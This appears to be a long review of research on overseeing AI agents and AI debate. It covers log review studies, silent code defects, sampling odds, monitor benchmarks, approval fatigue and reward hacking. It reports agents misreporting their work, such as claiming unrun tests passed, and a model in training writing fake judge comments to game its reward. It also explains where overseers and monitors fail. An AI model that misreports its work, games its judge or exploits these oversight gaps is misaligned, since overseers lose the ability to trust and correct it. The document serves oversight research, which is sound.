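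To test for hidden aims, researchers could run the bridge debate and secretly ask half of the honest debaters to make the maintenance crew look responsible. After the verdict, they would ask the judges what caused the damage. If the two groups of judges are equally accurate about the bridge but disagree about the crew, the debaters have influenced them in a way that verdict scores would not show.

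## Tests on agent records and code too long to read

In the experiments with hidden stories and time limits, researchers limited what the judge could see. The overseer of a long-running AI agent has access to the whole record but leaves most of it unread because it is too long. Several studies from 2026 look at how people oversee agents in practice, or at tools meant to help them. In some, researchers plant faults in the agent's work or check its answers by hand, so they still know which judgments are right.

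### Errors in a browser agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

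In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it. The cart contained only two, so reading more of the log would not have helped.

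Participants found the record wordy and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement it had met. The full record was always available.

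| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the result. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly.

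In the third study, the researchers added an improved specification to the ordinary interface. Each requirement now had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant place in the record. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers set a loose limit of five minutes per answer, and people took just under four on average. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

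| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People accepted the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the ordinary one. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary interface. An overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers therefore gained only some time, and became more confident in the mistakes that remained. With only 12 participants, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just statistically significant.

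The ticks probably caused some of the harm. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The checklist thus made the agent's claims more convincing without any further evidence for them. A better version might leave a requirement blank until something other than the agent had checked it.

### Faults that pass the tests

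Besides interviewing users of AI agents, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled study with 36 people. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and code with a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

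Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases they checked the code more than required, but many of the extra checks could not have revealed the defect. For example, one task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't expose this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

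| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Had code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came at the start, when many people only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, output on the participant's screen exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise what it meant.

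Anyone measuring oversight should record what people check, because the amount of activity is not very informative. People who fixed a defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a smaller share of that time typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

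Halfway through the session, participants learned how their first three programs had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They did extra checks equally often in both halves, but chose more useful ones in the second. An average over the whole session therefore mixes work done when participants had no particular reason for suspicion with work done after they had learned about their mistakes. Only the earlier work resembles that of an overseer whose agent has seemed reliable for months.

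Results ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% is not a general rate for code review. The tasks were also single functions, short enough to read in full. Reviewers of a long program face the same difficulties as the participants and must also find the right function.

### What developers read and what they trust

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most were very experienced programmers, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. Much of their oversight happened before the agent started, such as telling it which files it must never delete or working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. Many had split the job into small tasks to make the results easy to review, which may also have made watching seem unnecessary.

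They did most of their checking afterwards, and relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as evidence that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another read and approved every line on serious projects, because colleagues would expect them to explain how the code worked. Careful reviewers had to start again after each correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others.

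There is evidence against at least two of these shortcuts. Passing tests misled many participants in the study of silent defects. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' stated plans with the logs of 2,646 real coding sessions and found that, on average, the agents never carried out 28% of the steps they had planned.

The interviews are more than a year old, and agents now take on far larger jobs. Suppose an agent translates a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in ten days, and one engineer supervises it. To read that many lines in ten eight-hour days, the engineer would have to read about 100 lines a minute. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so the engineer could check only a small part of the result.

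A code translation is easier to test than most projects because the old program shows how the new one should behave. Developers can run both on the same input and compare the results. They still have to trust, among other things, that the new code handles rare errors no test triggers, is secure against inputs nobody tried, and is clear enough for people to maintain. An entirely new program has no old version to compare it with, so the overseer also has to decide what correct behaviour is.

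### Reading a random sample

An overseer who can't read everything could read a random sample. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them are faulty, and the overseer reads 100 chosen at random. Each faulty action has a 90% chance of being left out, so the overseer has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five.

This assumes that the overseer recognises every fault they read. The last column of the table instead assumes that they recognise 39% of them, as participants did with silent defects.

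| Share of actions read | Chance of finding at least one fault, if the overseer recognises every fault | Chance of finding all five, if the overseer recognises every fault | Chance of finding at least one, if the overseer recognises 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% | 34% |
| 45% | 95% | 2% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Finding one fault may be enough if the overseer only has to decide whether the run needs a full review, but it is far from enough if every faulty action does damage. A sample with no faults is also weak evidence that the whole run has none. If 20 of the 1,000 actions were faulty, a 10% sample would miss all of them about 12% of the time.

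A filter that picks out suspicious actions can improve these odds. Suppose it flags 100 actions and has a 60% chance of flagging each of the five faults. An overseer who reads those 100 and recognises 39% of faults then has a 74% chance of finding at least one, compared with 18% for a random sample of the same size. This assumes that the filter catches or misses each fault independently, but it will miss all five if they are of a type it overlooks. It would therefore be sensible to spend part of the reading time on a random sample of the unflagged actions.

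It may also help to read more of the early part of a record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors behind 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the 88 runs from their main source, the median error began 18% of the way through. Reading the first 18% of each run would include the start of the error about half the time, compared with 18% for a random sample of the same size.

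In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and the agents almost always ignored it or noted it and carried on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify distances to gyms remarked that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An attentive reader might have caught such errors. But an AI model traced them, and nobody checked whether it agreed with human readers. The model also had the information that every run had failed, which an overseer would not have. Most of these runs were also much shorter than those that are hard to oversee today.

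Wang and colleagues also found a problem without relying on the AI model's annotations. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An overseer who read only the final answer would have been judging a reply that was not based on finished work.

### Summaries that agents write about themselves

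Developers often start with the summary that the agent writes at the end of a session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched the claims in summaries from 5,851 sessions to the logs of the agents' actions, which the surrounding software, rather than the agent, records. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

That figure mainly shows that summaries are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and each claim could match at most one action. Even an honest summary of that length could therefore account for only 7% of the actions, and a sentence like "I updated all the tests" would count as one action however many edits it covered. Summaries were also about equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code, so the overseer can't tell from an incomplete summary that something went wrong.

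Some individual claims are more worrying. According to one summary, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. According to another, the agent had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such action. An overseer can catch these false claims by searching the log for the command each one would have required, instead of reading all of it.

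Comparing the summary with the plan is a poor substitute for checking the log. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more the order of actions in its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). The plan and the summary can therefore agree even when the agent did something else.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had another AI model check the claims, then judged 99 of them by hand. The model accepted 67% of these as supported by the log, compared with 36% in the hand check. Most of the disagreements were in the agent's favour, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Anyone who builds an automatic checker of this kind should test it against human judgments first, because an overseer who relies on a lenient checker will accept more false claims.

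### Tools that link to the evidence

Other tools point the overseer to particular places in the record. Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues used on the 13-million-token research run, puts recorded facts and AI-generated labels on one timeline. Ordinary code extracts the facts, such as when a human operator sent a message or how many tokens each step used. AI models add the labels, which describe what the agent was doing. Each item links to its place in the transcript, so a reviewer who doubts a label can read the passage it describes.

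To test the labels, Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs, so the labels are fairly repeatable. But the same model could make the same mistake five times, and nobody compared its labels with human ones. The agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the labeller may overlook the same things as the agent.

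The built-in labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked each sub-agent to do, which may differ from what it did. To see how the sub-agents worked together, the researchers tracked the files that one agent wrote and another later read. They found 922 such connections, and the purpose of 558 remained unclear. The report shows these gaps, so a reviewer at least knows where to look. No one has yet tested whether reviewers catch more faults with Transect than without it.

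Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test for AI monitors, which are models that read an agent's work and list the decisions a person should check. Their test, AgentMonBench, has three parts, each with its own way of establishing the ground truth:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from the description of a program. The monitor must find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer covers.
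- In SilentSwap, they make five changes to a program that break its documented behaviour but pass all the existing tests. The monitor must find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real coding session up to the point just before the user objected to something. It must identify the decision that led to the objection.

The researchers also proposed preparing the material for the monitor with software that follows fixed rules and uses no AI model. It divides the code or the session into pieces, groups the pieces that belong to the same activity, links related activities, and keeps a reference from each piece to its source. This raised most scores for the eight models they tested. On FeedbackTrace, however, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, and one scored slightly lower on two of the three measures with the prepared material than without it.

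FeedbackTrace has another weakness as a test of oversight, because it contains only decisions that a user noticed. Users most need a monitor for the decisions they overlook. SilentSwap comes closer to testing this because the existing tests don't catch its changes, though someone designed the changes that way.

Sun and colleagues scored AI monitors but did not test people using a monitor's list. An overseer can open each linked passage and decide whether the concern is justified, but can't use the list to find a decision the monitor left out. The list might even make them check everything else less carefully. An experiment could test this by giving three groups the same faulty records, with no list for the first group, a complete list of the faults for the second, and a list with half the faults missing for the third. If the third group found fewer of the unlisted faults than the first, the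 incomplete list would be doing harm.

### Proofs that a computer checks

The overseer can have a computer check some claims about code. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If an agent proves a statement about its code and the proof assistant accepts the proof, the overseer doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is.

An accepted proof also covers every case the statement describes, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Proofs therefore suit claims that a single exception would make false, such as the claim that a program never skips a permission check. Random samples and debates that need stable arguments handle such claims badly.

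The overseer still has to read the statement being proved. Suppose an agent proves that its program deletes a file only after the permission check has approved the deletion. That statement would be true even if the check approved every request, so the overseer must read the program's definition of the check and any other definitions the statement depends on. They must also read the assumptions, such as that the operating system identifies users correctly, and make sure that the proof is about the code that will run and not a simplified model of it.

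An agent that writes both the code and the statement can prove something weaker than what the user wanted, even by accident. It is safer if a person writes the statement, or at least reads it before seeing the code. A 300-line statement about a 50,000-line program would reduce the reading by more than 99%, but a mistake in those 300 lines could make the proof useless. A proof also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

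For much of what agents do, there is no exact statement to prove, so somebody still has to look at the record. No theorem can establish that a literature review is fair, or that the family visiting the aquarium wanted the price for local residents.

### Approval fatigue

The tools described so far assume an attentive overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the present design of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents ask for approval repeatedly, and people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Agents also do the work that used to keep overseers' skills in practice, so overseers become less able to judge that work.

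Developers may then make the problem worse if they train agents on these approvals. Like RLHF with hurried raters, this training would favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Here, though, the agent's own requests have helped to tire the people who approve them.

The argument relies mostly on research into other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own work. It doesn't show how quickly, or by how much, people get worse at overseeing agents. In the study of silent defects, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code between the failure and the defect. A single success may have been enough to make people relax, but only six people contributed to the second figure.

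Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue would affect a system in which a filter either allows an action or sends it to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a limit of, say, 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose an attacker hides one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones, and the filter sends 88% of the harmless ones to the reviewer. By the time the harmful action arrives, the reviewer has done 44 reviews, 19 over the limit, and misses it about 38% of the time. If the filter sends only 26% of the harmless actions, the reviewer has done 13 reviews and catches the harmful one.

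In a simulation with 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw every action. At the best setting, the reviewer saw 64% of the actions and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These results follow from the decline in attention that Turan assumed but did not measure in people. The simulated reviewer also never makes a mistake while fresh and never recovers during a break. The simulation shows that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, but a company can't use it to decide how many to send.

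One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that reading explanations also takes attention, and that explanations can create unjustified trust. The third study of Magentic-UI supports this reply, since the improved interface made people more confident without reducing the number of wrong answers they accepted.

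The objection about adapting is stronger. Participants in the study of silent defects became much better at finding them after getting feedback on their earlier work. But the researchers could give that feedback because they knew where the defects were. An overseer at work seldom learns about a fault they missed unless it causes visible damage.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies, including rotating staff, having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, and planting known errors in the agent's output. Planted errors would give overseers the missing feedback and measure how well they are doing. Measuring this precisely takes a fair number of errors. If an overseer catches 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two groups, a company would need about 80 planted errors before a decline and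 80 after it to detect a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 20%. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real ones, and before the work went into use, somebody would have to remove every one that the overseer missed.

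## Judging whether a result carries over to real oversight

Most of the evidence for debate comes from experiments in which researchers hid a text from the judge. A future AI system may have read more than its overseer and may also reason better, argue better and know more about the world. Anyone applying these results has to judge how much of the real difficulty a hidden text reproduces.

### Less informed or less able

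Khan and colleagues hid a text from the judge for practical reasons. When they hid nothing and used GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than GPT-4's ordinary answers on nine of ten benchmarks. On very hard science questions, the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case. The researchers suspected that a weaker model judging GPT-4's debates was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from them. Hiding a story let them keep their best model as the judge, and that model could tell good debaters from bad ones more reliably.

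*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists as another advantage that the experimenter knows exactly what the advisers know and the judge doesn't. Weaker AI judges may follow arguments so badly that their verdicts are mostly noise, and their weaknesses may not resemble a person's disadvantage against a superhuman system. Suitable tasks are also hard to find. If a task is too easy, ordinary human ratings are good enough, and if it is too hard, today's models can't do it well enough for training to start.

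Kenton and colleagues object that, in the long run, people and AI will probably also differ in logic, mathematics, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should include those differences. Michael and colleagues concede that their results may not extend to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

The objection matters because the judge has to both receive the decisive evidence and understand it. Suppose advisers present it in 90% of cases, and the judge guesses between two answers whenever it is missing or they don't understand it. A judge who always understands the evidence is right 95% of the time. A judge who understands it in only 60% of the cases where it is presented is right 77% of the time (0.54 + 0.46 ÷ 2). Experiments with hidden stories mostly measure whether the judge receives the evidence, because a sentence about an invoice left in a car is easy to understand.

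Experiments that hide a story from the overseer test the right limitation if real overseers mainly lack time to read, as Shlegeris expects for early transformative systems. Google DeepMind gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. No lawyer could check it quickly, but a second AI could point to a few faulty lines for a person to judge. If those lines are hard to understand, the experiments' results are probably too optimistic.

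### Tests with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with other methods on nine sets of questions, using about five million model outputs. The advisers were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four AI models served as judges. For three sets, the advisers had an article that the judge could not see. For the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advisers saw. The table compares debate with the judge's unaided answers on the text questions.

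| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges when nothing is hidden from the judge, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the advisers. So debate had little or no benefit when the judge was less skilled than the advisers but had the same information. Even on the tasks that normally hid an article from the judge, every judge did better when it could read the article than when it judged a debate about it.

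The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opposing argument. In debates about a story hidden from the judge, it sometimes missed clear arguments too, but more often the honest debater failed to present the evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* repeated this kind of test with newer models. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the full problem and solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison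 condition had no critic, but it was harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because no model had to defend an answer chosen by the experimenters.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own, according to a review of the transcripts.

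| Task | Advisers | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

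In the first three pairs, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but was still significant. The last two gains are not significant.

Debate worked when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs the critic had no such advantage, and the judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an experimenter can measure both conditions on tasks with known answers before relying on debate elsewhere. The results also fit Khan and colleagues' suspicion that their early judges were too weak, since the most capable pairs gained the most.

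### People judging unfamiliar science

Neither of those studies had human participants. Carro and colleagues analysed answers from 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest. People chose an answer, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

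The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% described earlier comes from only 92 of these people. Two other groups also read debates and gave an answer before joining a discussion. The table includes those answers, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| What people had read or done | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
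| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

The first group got 53 of 92 right, which is consistent with a true accuracy between about 47% and 68%, so it improved but may have ended no better than chance. The evidence is firmer for the three debate groups together, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That is clearly above chance but still a poor basis for approving anything important.

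People were no more accurate after consultancy, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The consultancy group had only 80 people, so the difference in final accuracy between consultancy and debate could be due to chance.

Debate mostly didn't help AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite significant. The other three commercial models showed no significant change, and all three small open models got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the answers from training, so they had less to learn.

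The people in the experiment mainly lacked facts, and the questions took little reasoning once they had them. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people who lack knowledge, even when there is no document to quote from. It provides little evidence about whether debate helps with a gap in reasoning, and other evidence on that is limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions a 2024 study by Rein in which people with no coding experience judged AI debates about code, with mostly negative results.

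*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, concluded from the early experiments that judges gain little from debate once they know as much as the advisers. The programming and puzzle results are an exception for capable AI judges, but nobody has yet shown the same for human judges.

### Quotes that the judge can trust

Kenton and colleagues also object to verified quotes. These appear to have produced most of the effect in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and real overseers may have nothing like them.

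For agent traces, though, a quote checker is realistic. If the surrounding software keeps the log, a program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in it. This doesn't show that the passage is true, since an agent can report that all tests passed without running any. An overseer should therefore give more weight to quotes from recorded actions than to quotes from the agent's descriptions. Khan and colleagues suggest that in other fields, simulations or experimental data could replace quotes.

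The people in Carro and colleagues' study improved without verified quotes, but they ended up far less accurate than the judges in the hidden-story debates. The two groups judged different questions, so it is unclear how much the missing quotes contributed to the gap. An experimenter could find out by running the same debates with and without the quote checker.

### Answers that rest on a few sentences

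Extra rounds of debate didn't help on QuALITY, perhaps because a few sentences are enough to answer many of the questions and the opening statements already include them. If so, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the experiments barely test whether advisers can expose flaws in each other's answers, which is supposed to be debate's main strength.

Much of real oversight also consists of looking for flaws, and the experiments are a reasonable guide to that work because one short passage may be enough to prove a flaw exists. They are a poor guide when the overseer has to confirm that an agent never did something, or decide whether a long literature review is fair. Michael and colleagues also warn that on some questions even the best arguments from both sides might be too complex for the judge, and the debate would end in a stalemate.

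### Advisers trained to win

In the experiments with human judges, none of the advisers had trained for long against a judge whose mistakes they could learn to exploit. Michael and colleagues warn that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters argued badly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did train the debaters, but it used a small model and stories hidden from the judge.

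*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a harder test in which nothing is hidden. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking is when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems in the role of Alice. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, judged each solution eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, the model playing Alice also learned to play Bob, who argued that the solution was wrong and whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

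Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write fake comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, whereas with Bob it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers produced a peak of 77.3%.

Debate succeeded only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think that advisers will exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

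The word limit also left Bob too little room to explain subtle errors. In the earlier example of the skipped permission check, a critic would have to quote the function, quote the later change to the setting, and explain how they connect. If each quote takes 50 words, a 150-word critique leaves only 50 for the explanation. A fault involving four distant passages would not fit. Khan and colleagues also limited the length of arguments, so their results may not hold for advisers with no length limit.

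Another experiment in the same paper suggests that finding the error is easier than convincing the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotes from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him even though it could see the solution. A quote checker would have caught the invented quotes.

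It is also unclear whether debate would work with a model that is trying to deceive its overseers. As a mild test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training for reward soon overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. A model that had acquired deceptive aims during training might behave differently.

### AI judges in place of people

AI judges make large experiments affordable, but they can give misleading results about people. In the hidden-story debates, human judges were much more accurate than AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people but not most AI judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that AI judges are at a disadvantage because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, not to weigh opposing arguments. AI judges could also make a method look better than it would be with human judges, for example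 if the method requires reading hundreds of transcripts without losing concentration.

An AI judge is the right test subject if an AI will do the real judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. It also acknowledges that its judge and advisers had similar designs and training, so people overseeing a superhuman system may fail in different ways than its judge did.

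Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in a post about *Human-AI Complementarity* that people remain necessary because they are the source of information about human values. A commenter objected that if an AI could predict how a committee of people would respond, the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would still have to check the predictions against real people.

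To check whether results from AI judges carry over to people, a team could test 20 versions of a method with AI judges, then test the best, the worst and one from the middle with people. If the three rank in a different order with people, the AI results are a poor guide to which versions would help human overseers.

### Checks for assessing a study

**Did the researchers vary how much the judge could see?** A result doesn't show what happens when the judge sees less of the source. If accuracy is 88% when the judge sees 10% of a source but 70% when the judge sees 1%, a study that tested only 10% would be a poor guide to cases where overseers read very little of the record. Kenton and colleagues compared only a hidden article with a fully visible one. When nothing is hidden, researchers can vary the judge's ability instead. In the training experiment on mathematics, a rebuttal from Alice helped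 only when the judge was weakened, so a study with one judge could have reached the opposite conclusion.

**Was the evidence spread out?** The study should report accuracy separately for questions that can be answered from one passage and questions that require several. Suppose judges get 90% of the single-passage questions right and 60% of the others. Their overall accuracy is 84% if four fifths of the questions need only one passage, but 66% if only one fifth do.

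**Did the advisers have a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses?** Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments is a much weaker test than thousands of rounds of training. An evaluation of trained advisers should cover the whole course of training, not just the best point. In the mathematics experiment, the two methods' peak accuracies were only two percentage points apart. Debate's larger benefit was that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

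**Did the same people provide the ceiling?** A ceiling taken from other people can greatly change the share of the gap recovered, as it did for Khan and colleagues' human judges. The floor needs checking too. In the mathematics paper, debate recovered 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy of a model trained without a critic (the floor) and that of a model trained on the correct answers (the ceiling). That 45% isn't comparable with the shares for hidden stories, where the floor is a judge with no help.

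Overall accuracy can hide how many wrong outputs a judge accepted. Kenton and colleagues let consultants choose which answer to defend, and on questions about an article hidden from the judge, the consultants chose correctly 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with them would be 88% accurate while accepting every wrong answer. A judge who accepted 90% of the right answers and rejected 60% of the wrong ones would be only 86% accurate, but would accept about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 12. The problem gets worse when errors are rare. If one action in a hundred is harmful, an overseer who approves everything is 99% accurate.
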